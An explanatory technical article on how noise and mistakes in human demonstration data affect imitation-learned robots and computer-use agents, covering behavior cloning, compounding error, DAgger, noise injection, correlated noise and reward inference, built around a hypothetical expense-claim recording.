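# Quality and noise in human demonstration data used to train learned agents

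## How agents learn from recorded human behavior, and where errors enter

Many robots, software agents and game-playing programs learn by copying people. A person drives a van, steers a robot arm by remote control or fills in a web form while a computer logs what they could see and what they did. A learning algorithm then adjusts a model until it produces similar actions in similar situations. Researchers call this imitation learning and use it when showing a task is easier than writing rules or a scoring formula for it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But people misread instructions, get lost in unfamiliar tools and make slips, and the logging itself goes wrong, so the training data contain these errors as well as the skill.

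A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task, for an agent to copy. The person is called the demonstrator, or the operator when controlling a robot. Each attempt yields a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions from start to finish. A robot trajectory pairs camera images and joint positions with motor commands, and researchers usually collect it by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. A trajectory for a computer-use agent, a model that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, pairs screenshots with clicks and keystrokes. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents a software trajectory as (I, ⟨s₀, a₀⟩, ⟨s₁, a₁⟩, …), where I is the instruction, each pair is a screen state and an action, and the last action declares the task finished. The algorithm learns a policy from many trajectories, which is a rule that maps what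 the agent observes to what it does. One run of the trained policy is called a rollout.

Such a list of pairs has already been edited. The recording tool that Wang and colleagues built runs in the background on the demonstrator's own computer and captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the operating system's description of on-screen elements. A typical task produces thousands of low-level events. The software joins key presses into typed text and keeps only the start and end of each mouse movement, which reduces the average to 18.6 steps per task across 22,625 tasks. This removes some human untidiness before training, since a wandering mouse path leaves almost no trace in the merged version. By contrast, *CUA-Suite* (2026), a collection of about 10,000 tasks in 87 applications, keeps the cursor's whole path and continuous video at 30 frames per second.

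### Behavior cloning

The most widely used method, behavior cloning, applies ordinary supervised learning to the recordings. The agent learns to predict the human's action from the observation, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label from a photograph. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes an early example, ALVINN, a network that learned in under five minutes to drive a modified Chevrolet van from a human driver's reactions, and then drove at up to 20 miles per hour. UNSW's *Behavioural Cloning*, a page from a group that cloned pilots in aircraft simulators, presents the method as a way to capture skills that people use without conscious thought.

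Training means minimizing a loss, a number that is large when the policy predicts badly. In its standard form the loss is

L(θ) = Σ −log π_θ(a | s)

where s is an observation, a is the action the person took there, π_θ(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to that action, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model. The sum runs over every recorded step. A step to which the policy gives probability 0.95 adds about 0.05 to the loss, and a step to which it gives 0.01 adds 4.6. Lowering the total therefore pushes probability toward whatever the person did.

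The formula doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones, because it has no term for whether the task succeeded or whether the person would do the same again. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh explain in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* that, up to a constant, minimizing this loss means minimizing the statistical distance between the policy's choices and the demonstrator's, so the ideal result is a policy that behaves exactly as the demonstrator did, faults included. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) trace the problem to the data used in training. The derivation of the loss calls for a dataset of ideal actions, the ones people meant to show, but no such dataset exists, so developers use the recorded actions instead.

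### One expense claim and five kinds of error

In a hypothetical case, a manager asks an office worker on 2 May to file last month's travel expenses in software the worker has never used. The worker has lost track of the date and thinks the manager means March. A recorder runs throughout.

| Step | On the screen | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page | Opens "Reports", which holds no claim form |
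| 2 | Reports page | Opens "Approvals", also wrong |
| 3 | Approvals page | Opens "New claim" |
| 4 | Blank form | Chooses March as the period |
| 5 | Form | Types the amount |
| 6 | Form | Aims for "Attach receipt" and hits "Clear form" beside it |
| 7 | Box asking whether to clear the form | Clicks "Cancel" |
| 8 | Form | Attaches the receipt |
| 9 | Finished form | Clicks "Submit"; the recorder saves the screenshot late, with the confirmation page already up |

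The wrong month is an intent mismatch, a gap between the recorded task and what the person was trying to do. This kind of error is hard to detect because the worker performs the action well. Sagheb and Losey describe a demonstrated action as a = a* + ε, where a* is the action the person meant to take and ε is the slip. Their method accordingly assumes that all demonstrators are trying to teach the same task, even if their skill differs. At step 4 the slip is zero because the worker meant to choose March and did. A reviewer looking for clumsiness would pass the step, and so would any check of single actions. The loss is also higher for the better policy. At this step, a policy that gives April a probability of 0.95 and March 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, while one that gives March 0.95 has a loss of 0.05.

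A recording and its instruction can also mismatch when the person acts sensibly but someone, or some program, later gives the recording the wrong title. *CUA-Master* (2026), which describes a system that mines tutorial videos for training examples, includes a prompt telling a checking model to reject a recording if the steps do not carry out the goal in its title, even if each action looks plausible by itself. Comparing the whole trajectory with the instruction is about the only way to catch this error.

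Steps 1 and 2 are unfamiliarity errors, detours the worker takes because the software is new to them. Sagheb and Losey list similar errors in robotics, including pressing the wrong joystick button, taking a convoluted path to a target, and being confused by an interface's delays or control mappings. These errors are seldom random, because if the word "Reports" misleads one newcomer, it will probably mislead the next. They also lengthen the recording, and Belkhale and colleagues point out that a longer task gives the policy more steps at which it can depart from what the demonstrator did.

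The click on "Clear form", by contrast, is execution noise, a small and roughly random deviation from the intended action. The worker knew the right button but clicked slightly to one side of it. In a robot arm's motion, such deviations tend to cancel out over many demonstrations because one operator drifts left and another right. They cancel less well on a screen, where a few pixels can separate two buttons with opposite effects. Sagheb and Losey give a related warning about their own method, which treats numerically close actions as close in meaning. Where neighboring values stand for distinct behaviors, they say designers should consider fewer alternatives or choose another measure of distance.

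A structural error is a wrong action at a decisive moment that does not average out across demonstrations. The term describes an error's effect on training, whatever its cause, so it overlaps with the other terms. Choosing March is structural if other workers misread the request in the same way, and opening "Reports" is structural if newcomers generally do it. Whether an agent repeats an error depends on how many people make it and on how the agent turns probabilities into actions. Suppose a hundred workers start from the same home page, and ten open "Reports" while ninety go straight to the claim form. The loss is lowest when the policy gives "Reports" a probability of 0.1. An agent that always takes the most probable action will never open "Reports", while one that samples actions according to their probabilities will open it one time in ten. If sixty of the hundred workers open "Reports",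 the first agent will open it every time.

Step 9 contains a recording error, which is a fault in the log or its labels rather than a mistake by the worker. The worker clicked "Submit" while the finished form was on screen, but the recorder paired that click with the confirmation page, which has no "Submit" button. Training on this step would teach the agent to click on empty space after the work is done.

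Timing faults of this kind are common enough that builders of recording tools design around them. *PC Agent* (2024) keeps the latest screenshot in memory and, when the user acts, saves that image, which is about 0.1 seconds old. This avoids the confirmation-page problem but probably leaves another, since the pointer is usually already on the button by then. A model trained on such images can learn to click wherever the pointer is, which fails when no human has moved it to the right place. Wang and colleagues therefore go back to the moment before the mouse began to move and take the last visibly different frame before it. *T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, 2026), which extracts trajectories from tutorial videos, likewise searches backwards for a frame with the cursor away from its target. It also discards videos whose makers drew boxes or arrows around the button to press, since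 these marks also show the model where to click.

A frame from too long before the action can also be wrong, because the screen may not have finished drawing. *UI-Mate* (Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, 2026) repairs human recordings by using an earlier frame when the pointer reveals the answer and a later one when the interface had not finished loading. A screenshot taken after an action may also fail to show what the action did. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a test of whether models understand changes on a desktop, lists slow rendering, incomplete saves, background programs and notifications that appear midway as reasons for this.

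Recorders also lose clicks or assign them to the wrong element. *Can You Mimic Me?* (2025), a study of tools that record and replay actions on Android phones for debugging, found that short intervals between actions were an important cause. If this also holds for recordings used to train agents, a fast worker could leave a less accurate log than a slow one.

### Behavior that only looks like error

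Two people can do the same task correctly and still produce data that seem inconsistent. For example, one person might find a claim form through the menus while another types "claim" into a search box. If one operator steers a robot arm to the left of a cup and another steers it to the right, a policy that outputs a single average motion will drive the arm into the cup. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) lists the tendency to fit such mixed strategies poorly among the well-known limitations of behavior cloning. Developers have responded with models that can represent several separate options at once.

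Belkhale and colleagues nevertheless classify multiple strategies as "suboptimality", along with pauses and noisy actions. They do so because they define a dataset's quality by how closely the trained policy ends up visiting the same situations as the demonstrator, and a simple policy strays further when the demonstrations disagree. Quality in this sense depends on both the data and the learning algorithm, so a mixed dataset that works poorly for one model may suit another. The definition helps predict the results of training, but it would be an unfair way to judge the demonstrators, and a filter based on it could discard good work.

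People also act on information that the agent cannot see. Before step 5, the worker pauses for a few seconds to read the amount off a paper receipt. The worker has made no mistake, but the pause looks like hesitation. No screenshot contains the amount, so the agent can only learn from this step to type a plausible one.

Many robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, predict a short run of actions, and carry out several of them before observing again. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained such policies on four simulated tasks, once on human demonstrations and once on demonstrations from automated experts whose choices depended only on what the policy could observe. With the automated experts' data, the policies did best when they observed again after every action, or close to it. With human data, observing that frequently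 lowered success, which peaked when the policies carried out several actions between observations.

The researchers then gave the automated expert in one task, attaching a table leg, some human-like habits. It followed a plan fixed in advance, delayed for up to 16 steps, and tried repeatedly to line up the leg. The pattern seen with human demonstrations reappeared. A policy that copies a pause from two frames cannot tell how long it has been pausing, and the simulated robots hovered over the leg, repeating reasonable approach motions without gripping it. With 1,000 of these demonstrations and a memory of 12 to 20 frames, policies that took a new observation after at most three actions succeeded 93.2% of the time, against 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. The margin is small, but the recordings were the same, so the hesitations did less harm when the policy could observe more of what caused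 them.

### Compounding error and the missing lessons in recovery

Even when a policy copies well, its own actions determine what it observes next, a problem that ordinary prediction does not have. A small mistake takes it to a situation the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples and is more likely to make another mistake. This is called compounding error, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) ranks the underlying shift in observations among the primary obstacles to relying on cloned policies. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. Let H be the number of steps in the task, called the horizon, and ε the probability that the policy errs in a situation drawn from the demonstrations. If one mistake can spoil every later step, each of the H steps carries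 a risk ε of losing up to H steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most H²ε. For a task of 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 4 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.2 if mistakes were independent.

The bound describes a worst case, and later work has produced both more and less favorable results. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that with the logarithmic loss given above, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the horizon, provided that the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range and the set of candidate policies is not too complex. Their guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, whom they do not assume to be any good, so an agent trained on the worker who filed the wrong month would be guaranteed only to do about as well as that worker. For continuous motion, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie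 (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a smooth, deterministic policy can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. They also show that plain behavior cloning keeps the errors limited if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible situations.

How much compounding error matters depends on the amount of data. On the table-leg task, Zeng and colleagues found clear signs of it with 100 demonstrations and only modest signs with 200 or more. They also ran three rounds of corrections, each adding 40 recordings in which the expert took over shortly before a failure. These fixed missed insertions and similar mistakes, but did not stop the endless hovering of policies trained on the expert with human-like habits, whose corrections showed the same habits. This evidence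 comes from one simulated task, but it suggests that compounding error does not explain every failure.

Compounding error is also a reason not to rely only on flawless recordings. If the worker had known the software, the log would contain no detours and no misclick, and so no example of how to respond when a confirmation box for clearing the form appears. An agent trained on a thousand such logs might still misclick, and would then face that box for the first time. Wang and colleagues make this argument against earlier projects that required all-correct demonstrations, which in their view limit a model's ability to detect and recover from errors, and they dropped the requirement. Adding artificial variety does not fill the gap by itself. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) trains on noisy copies of each recorded state and notes that the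 copies widen the range of observations but supply no recovery actions. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, which lets the half-trained policy act, asks an expert for the right action in each situation it reaches, adds the answers to the dataset and trains the policy again. This method records what people do in situations a competent person would not have reached, and it needs an expert to be available during training.

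The worker's log already contains one such recovery, at step 7, which follows the misclick at step 6. Behavior cloning on the full log would teach the agent both the misclick and the recovery, but a developer can partly separate them. The loss in *UI-Mate* counts only the response at the current step and uses earlier steps as context, so a developer could keep the misclick in the agent's history and train only on the recovery. Steps 1 and 2 might also be better kept only as context. Step 4 needs a new label or a different month, and step 9 needs an earlier screenshot.

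Repairs like these are forms of curation, which means choosing, weighting, repairing or relabeling demonstrations before training. They take labor or computing time, and they can remove useful behavior along with the faults. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how often each kind of error occurs in real datasets and, above all, on whether the trained agent copies the error or the other demonstrations outweigh it.

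## Theory: what happens when an agent copies a noisy demonstrator

Whether good demonstrations outweigh an error depends partly on the training loss. Suppose that in state s, operators should move a gripper 10 mm to the right, and each recorded movement misses by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 mm. Many robot policies train on squared error, the sum of (a − π(s))² over the recorded actions a, which is smallest when the policy's output π(s) is the average of those actions. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so with 100 recordings the random errors largely cancel and the average typically falls within about 0.2 mm of the target. But if the operators are all newcomers and the joystick's settings make them overshoot by 3 mm, the average settles at 13 mm, and more recordings only bring it closer to that wrong value. If instead one operator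 in five presses the wrong button and the gripper stays still, the average falls to 8 mm, which is neither the correct movement nor the mistaken one.

With the logarithmic loss, the result depends on how the agent picks from the distribution it has learned. Suppose a screen has five buttons, and 40% of demonstrators press the right one while 15% press each of the other four. An agent that samples from this distribution is right 40% of the time. One that always takes the most likely action is right every time, although most of its demonstrators were wrong. A setting called temperature (τ) gives results between these two, usually by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change, at 0.5 the right button gets 64%, and at 0.25 it gets 93%.

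If all the mistakes fall on one button instead, because its label misleads people, the mistake becomes the most likely action. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 then cuts the share of right answers from 40% to 31%. More data also makes things worse. If people choose between two options and each is right with probability 0.4, a majority of 11 people is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%. If each is right with probability 0.6, the figures are about 75% and 98%.

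Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved the general version in *Transcendence*. A policy that exactly reproduces a mixture of demonstrators earns the average of their scores, so it cannot beat the best of them. It can if its actions are sampled at a low temperature. The proofs cover a single demonstrator who sometimes acts at random and a group in which each member is expert in some situations and random in the rest, so in both cases the mistakes are spread across different actions.

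They tested the idea on chess by training models to predict the text of games from the site Lichess, leaving out players above a rating cap. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of around 1500, measured over 300 games against a chess engine. The model with a cap of 1500 did not outperform the players in its data. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, whereas a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in the 1500 dataset did vary less. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model can therefore avoid a blunder that some players make at a decisive moment, as long as other players blunder differently or not at all.

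*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this result with simulated experts. Each of 100 experts knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on their statements answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but scored near the experts' own level when it sampled at a temperature of 1. Real non-experts often share misconceptions, as the researchers point out, and a majority vote cannot remove those.

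A model can still do better than its sources if people contribute more where they know more. For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues give the condition

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r is a demonstrator's expected score in situation x and g is that demonstrator's share of the data there. If accountants supply most of the recordings of accounting software, the condition probably holds. If a company assigns recording tasks to its workers at random, both shares are equal everywhere and the left side is zero.

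### From one state to a whole task

A task adds a complication, since each action changes what comes next. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues put their horizon-free guarantee in this form:

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J is the expected total reward, π\* is the demonstrator, π̂ is the trained policy, R is the most reward a task can give, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recordings. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and assumes that one candidate matches the demonstrator exactly. With R = 1, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 recordings guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, whether the task has 20 steps or 2,000. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so the example shows how the bound scales but is a poor guide to how much data a real project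 needs.

The horizon drops out of the bound because the proof is based on whole trajectories. The policy and the demonstrator follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. Disagreeing lowers the total reward by at most R.

A demonstrator who acts partly at random is harder to copy, even when the aim is only to do as well as that person. The main term of the bound becomes proportional to √(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n), so halving the loss takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. Here σ² is the variance in the value of the demonstrator's chosen action, summed over the steps of the task. Only variation that affects the outcome increases σ². For example, a worker who sometimes hits "Clear form" increases it, but one who finds the claim form sometimes through the menus and sometimes through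 the search box does not, provided both routes work equally well.

### Noise at every step

These guarantees compare the agent with the demonstrator as recorded. Developers usually want more: an agent that does as well as the person would have done without the slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study that goal with a simple model of a noisy demonstrator:

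π_η = (1 − η)π\* + ην

At each step the person takes the intended action, drawn from the clean policy π\*, with probability 1 − η. Otherwise the action comes from a noise distribution ν, and the task continues from wherever that action leads. Even if the learner knows both η and ν and corrects for them in its loss, their guarantee for training on fixed recordings is

D(π̂, π\*) ≲ (1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^(−H−2) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

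D is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two policies produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities and 1 when their trajectories never overlap. The sign ≲ omits a constant factor. κ limits how much probability the noise may put on an action relative to the policies being compared, and κ = 1 suffices when those policies are deterministic. To hold D fixed, n must grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), apart from the mild factor 1 + ηκ. Without any limit κ, n still grows exponentially in H, and halving D takes about four times the data.

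For a task of 50 steps, the main factor works out as follows.

| Noise rate η | Recordings with no noisy action | Growth in data, (1 − η)^−52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61% | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 36% | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 14 |
| 0.10 | 0.5% | 240 |

The middle column gives the intuition. To learn what the clean demonstrator does at step 50, the learner needs recordings that are still on the clean path by then. At a noise rate of 0.1, only about five recordings in a thousand get that far without a noisy action. The other 995 may not show any of the late steps that the agent will face if it behaves well.

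Recordings that contain errors may also hold a good deal of useful information. The worker who misclicked "Clear form" and pressed "Cancel" was back on the clean path at once, and the rest of that recording is as informative as any other. Sriraman and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case by constructing tasks that do not allow such returns. Their lower bound is also weaker than their upper bound, with a factor of ηκ(1 − η)^(−H−1). For 50 steps and κ = 1, this factor is about 22 at a noise rate of 0.1 but only 0.06 at 0.02. The theory therefore establishes a heavy worst-case penalty for long tasks with frequent errors, roughly where η is well above 1/H, but none for a 50-step task with an error rate of 2%.

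### Asking the demonstrator again

Ross and colleagues developed DAgger, a method in which an expert labels the correct action in situations that a partly trained policy reaches. In a racing game, it learned to steer from a human player and outperformed earlier methods. Later theory made this advantage look smaller. Foster and colleagues proved that when the demonstrator is noise-free and the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as almost all modern policies do, asking for more labels cannot in general improve on behavior cloning's worst-case guarantee.

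When a noisy demonstrator slips during an ordinary recording, the slip moves the task to a new situation and so affects everything after it. When the policy is in control and the demonstrator only supplies labels, a slip at step 5 produces one wrong label and does not affect step 6. Sriraman and colleagues show that this arrangement reduces the factor (1 − η)^(−H−2), where η is the noise rate and H is the task length, to (1 − η)^−2. At a noise rate of 0.1, the reduced factor is 1.23 for a task of any length.

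Their general method for turning this into an algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to H² log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²) to bring the expected loss, scaled by the largest possible reward, down to ε. Raising the noise rate from 0.02 to 0.1 increases that number by about 19%, compared with a factor of more than 80 for fixed recordings of 50 steps. But H² is 2,500 at 50 steps, so the new guarantee is no better than the old one for tasks of that length. It is much better for longer tasks. At 200 steps and a noise rate of 0.1, H² is 40,000, while the offline factor is above a billion.

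Those results assume that the learner knows the noise. For a deterministic demonstrator with unknown noise, the researchers assume instead that the noise rate is at most α and that the noise puts at most a share ρ of its probability on any single action. Their guarantee then requires α(1 + ρ) < 1. This is the majority vote again, because the right action has a probability of at least 1 − α and any wrong one at most αρ, so the right action is guaranteed to be the most likely exactly when 1 − α > αρ. The noise rate can therefore approach 1 when errors scatter over many actions, which makes ρ small, but it must stay below one half when all errors are the same, which makes ρ = 1.

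Developers of language models use a similar procedure, on-policy distillation, to train a small "student" model from a larger "teacher". The student writes an answer, and at each position the teacher either supplies the next word it would have written or scores the student's word. Sriraman and colleagues tested versions of this procedure on two tasks. In one, a small model had to add 31 digits from 0 to 6, writing each running total as a remainder after division by 7. The noisy teacher had a 20% chance of writing a random digit at each total, and after its first wrong total it wrote only random digits. Under this rule, only about 0.3% of fixed recordings are correct throughout, or roughly 9,000 of the 3 million the researchers used.

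Behavior cloning on those recordings failed to learn the task. So did standard on-policy distillation, in which the student samples its own words and often reaches wrong totals, where the teacher's answers are useless. The researchers' variants, which had the student continue with its most likely digit, reached perfect accuracy. Asking the teacher again therefore worked only when the questions came from situations where its answers were informative. In runs with shorter sums and less noise, behavior cloning did better, and in some intermediate settings a little noise sped up its learning. The researchers suggest that this is because mild noise shows the learner situations slightly off the usual path.

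The other task was GSM-8K, a set of school math word problems. The teacher, a one-billion-parameter model, solved about 60% of the test problems at a temperature of 1. The noisy teacher was the same model at a temperature of 4, and it solved none. The student solved 9% before training. With the better teacher, every form of on-policy distillation beat behavior cloning, and the best reached about 40%. With the noisy teacher, behavior cloning lowered the student's score below its original 9%, and standard on-policy distillation lowered it to zero.

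The paper is inconsistent about how the new variants perform under that noise. The main text reports that only the variant where the teacher scores the student's words remained effective, but the appendix reports that the variant where the teacher supplies words also improved on the untrained student. The difference matters for human demonstrators because a person can say which button to press but cannot give an exact probability for every button.

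These experiments differ from collecting data from a person at a screen in several other ways. Someone who misclicks rarely acts at random for the rest of the task, so the addition experiment shows the mechanism in an extreme form. A human operator also can't answer the millions of queries that a program can. Querying a person can add noise, too. In DAgger's original form, control switches at random between the person and the robot during data collection, and Belkhale and colleagues note that people find this unnatural and control the robot less steadily.

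The noise model is also a simplification. It assumes that each step has its own chance of error, which earlier errors affect only by changing the situation the demonstrator faces. It requires a finite set of candidate policies that includes the clean demonstrator and, when the noise is unknown, the limits just described. Without such limits, the clean policy may be impossible to identify. If nine workers in ten choose March, their clicks look the same whether March was the right month or a common mistake. Researchers who try to infer people's goals from flawed behavior must also make assumptions about how people err.

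### Wrong labels and disturbed states

Noise in a demonstration can corrupt the recorded action, which gives the learner a wrong label. It can also disturb the situation while the recorded action remains what a competent person would do there, which has nearly the opposite effect. For example, when a gust pushes a drone off course and the pilot corrects it, the learner gets a useful example of how to recover.

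Developers can produce the second kind of noise on purpose. In noise injection, the robot executes the operator's command plus a random disturbance, the operator reacts to the result, and the recorder stores the command without the disturbance. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adjusted the disturbance to approximate the trained policy's errors, so that operators would demonstrate recoveries from mistakes the robot was likely to make. When people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, the method improved average performance by 62% over behavior cloning. It also kept the robot under competent control during data collection. On a simulated humanoid, injected noise lowered the demonstrator's reward by 5%, while the partly trained policies that DAgger ran received 80% less reward than the demonstrator.

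More recent theory explains why a single round of such data can be enough. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially in continuous motion, including when the demonstrator keeps an otherwise unstable system steady. In the worst of these cases, no algorithm that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid this growth. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that adding noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions, to the executed actions in some of the demonstrations removes the exponential growth without querying the demonstrator again. The noise produces examples in the directions where small errors would otherwise grow. In a simulated running task, sufficiently strong noise of this kind did about as well as DAgger and DART.

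Their proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth and deterministic, and that the demonstrator recovers from limited disturbances and the recorded commands are correct. A skilled operator may come close to meeting the assumptions about the demonstrator. But a novice already struggling with the joystick may respond to an extra disturbance with worse commands, and the procedure would then add wrong labels along with the new situations.

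Belkhale and colleagues offer terms that separate these effects. Action divergence is the distance between the trained policy's distribution of actions and the demonstrator's in a given state. Transition diversity is the variety of next states that follow from a given state under a policy, which in their analysis comes from randomness in the system. They bound the mismatch between the situations the two visit by

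(1/H) · Σ (H − t) · E[KL_t], for t = 0, …, H − 1

where KL_t is a standard measure of action divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) in the states the policy reaches at step t. The weight H − t is the number of steps remaining. In a 50-step task a mismatch at the first step counts 50 times as much as one of the same size at the last, so an inconsistent opening does more harm than an inconsistent ending.

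They then compared the two kinds of noise using scripted demonstrators in simulation. In one condition the noise disturbed the motion, and in the other it changed the demonstrator's actions. They set the noise levels so that the recordings covered equally varied situations in both conditions. One task was to steer a point around an obstacle, with 1,000 or 10 demonstrations. The other was to fit a square nut onto a peg, with 200 or 50 demonstrations.

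Disturbing the motion generally helped, but on the nut task too much disturbance spread the recordings too thinly. With the larger datasets, noise in the actions gave only moderately worse results than disturbing the motion, as one would expect of errors that average to zero. With the smaller datasets it was much worse, because the intended action cannot be inferred from a handful of noisy examples. Adding some disturbance of the motion also made the point-steering policy far less sensitive to noise in the actions. It is unclear how well these results carry over to human errors, which are seldom Gaussian and often shared. In recordings by real operators, step-by-step action variance did not reliably track the success of the trained policies.

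### Noise that persists

Even noise that averages to zero can permanently mislead a learner if it lasts longer than one step. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot trying to fly a drone straight in a persistent wind. The wind has pushed the drone to the left and is still turning its recorded heading further left. Being on the left is therefore correlated with heading left in the data, so a cloned policy may learn to steer away from the intended line.

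In their model the recorded action is

a_t = π\*(s_t) + u_t + u_(t−1)

where each disturbance u affects two successive actions. A small case shows the damage. Let s be the drone's distance from the line, let each action change s by its own amount, and let the pilot always intend to cancel the whole deviation, so that π\*(s) = −s. The deviation at step t is then u_(t−1) + u_(t−2), and the recorded action contains u_(t−1) as well. Half of the variation in the deviation comes from a disturbance that is still acting, and behavior cloning with unlimited data learns the rule −0.5s. The agent corrects half of each deviation, though the pilot always meant to correct all of it. If the disturbances lasted for one step only, the learned rule would be −s.

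Asking the pilot what to do in a given position would avoid the problem, since the wind does not affect the answer. For fixed recordings, Swamy and colleagues use instrumental variables, a technique from econometrics. The position one step earlier influences the current position but is unrelated to the disturbance that the current position and action share. In the small case, dividing the covariance of the earlier position with the current action by its covariance with the current position gives exactly −1, the pilot's true rule.

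Their two general algorithms extend this to nonlinear policies, one using a simulator and one without. Both came closer to the intended actions than behavior cloning did on three simulated control tasks, with artificial noise added to automated experts. The method can also help detect persistent noise in recordings. If its policy and the behavior-cloned one differ clearly on a large dataset, the recordings probably contain such noise, and the differences indicate where.

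The longer a disturbance lasts, the further back the algorithm must look for an unaffected position, and the less that position reveals about the present one. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the model to disturbances of other lengths and to demonstrators who react to something the agent cannot see, such as the amount on the worker's paper receipt. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that if the noise at all time steps is correlated, no analysis of the recordings can separate intended actions from noise. It assumes that the noise simply adds to the action and that its influence fades. The influence doesn't fade if the worker believes throughout the task that the claim is for March, because the recording then has no earlier moment free of that belief for an algorithm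 to use.

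## Theory: what flawed behavior reveals about intent

Averaging away noise won't correct the worker's mistaken month. A developer could instead try to infer what the worker wanted and build an agent that pursues it. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by estimating a reward function from a person's behavior. The function scores each action in each situation by how much it serves the person's goals. The agent then plans its actions to collect as much reward as it can.

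*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists the usual reasons for inferring people's preferences instead of copying their behavior: the agent may have to outperform people, work in a new environment or be interpretable. For example, an agent that knew a worker wanted April's expenses paid could file them in a redesigned form, where the worker's recorded clicks would be useless.

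The method needs an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. The most common one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which people pick better actions more often:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls β the rationality constant. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best action. For any positive β, the model predicts that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer than mistakes that lose less.

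Suppose 80 of 100 workers save a draft before submitting a form and 20 submit without saving. The model gives the odds of saving as exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in value between the two actions. The odds are 4 to 1, so the gap is ln 4 / β, or about 1.39 / β minutes if one unit of reward is worth one minute of a worker's time.

| Assumed β | Inferred value of saving first |
|---|---|
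| 10 | 0.14 minutes |
| 1 | 1.39 minutes |
| 0.1 | 13.9 minutes |
| −1 | −1.39 minutes |

If a software update makes saving one minute slower, an agent that assumes β = 10 will stop saving drafts, while one that assumes β = 1 will continue. The last row describes a person who tends to choose the worse action. Few developers would assume that, but it fits the 80 recordings equally well.

A wrong positive β often does less harm than the table suggests. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, which leaves the best action unchanged unless the agent must weigh that reward against something measured separately, such as the extra minute here. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the effect also depends on the amount of data and that most current Bayesian methods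 still require the designer to choose β.

A single β poorly describes people who are reliable at some steps and confused at others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which studies people's choices between language model outputs, therefore varies β with the expected reliability of each judgment. But no positive β can correct a misconception that most people share. If most newcomers open "Reports" by mistake, the model assigns that action the higher value.

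### Why behavior alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Some ambiguity remains even when the model of the person is right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behavior identifies a reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential", which is roughly a bonus that the person gains on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. These bonuses cancel out, so they don't change which actions are best.

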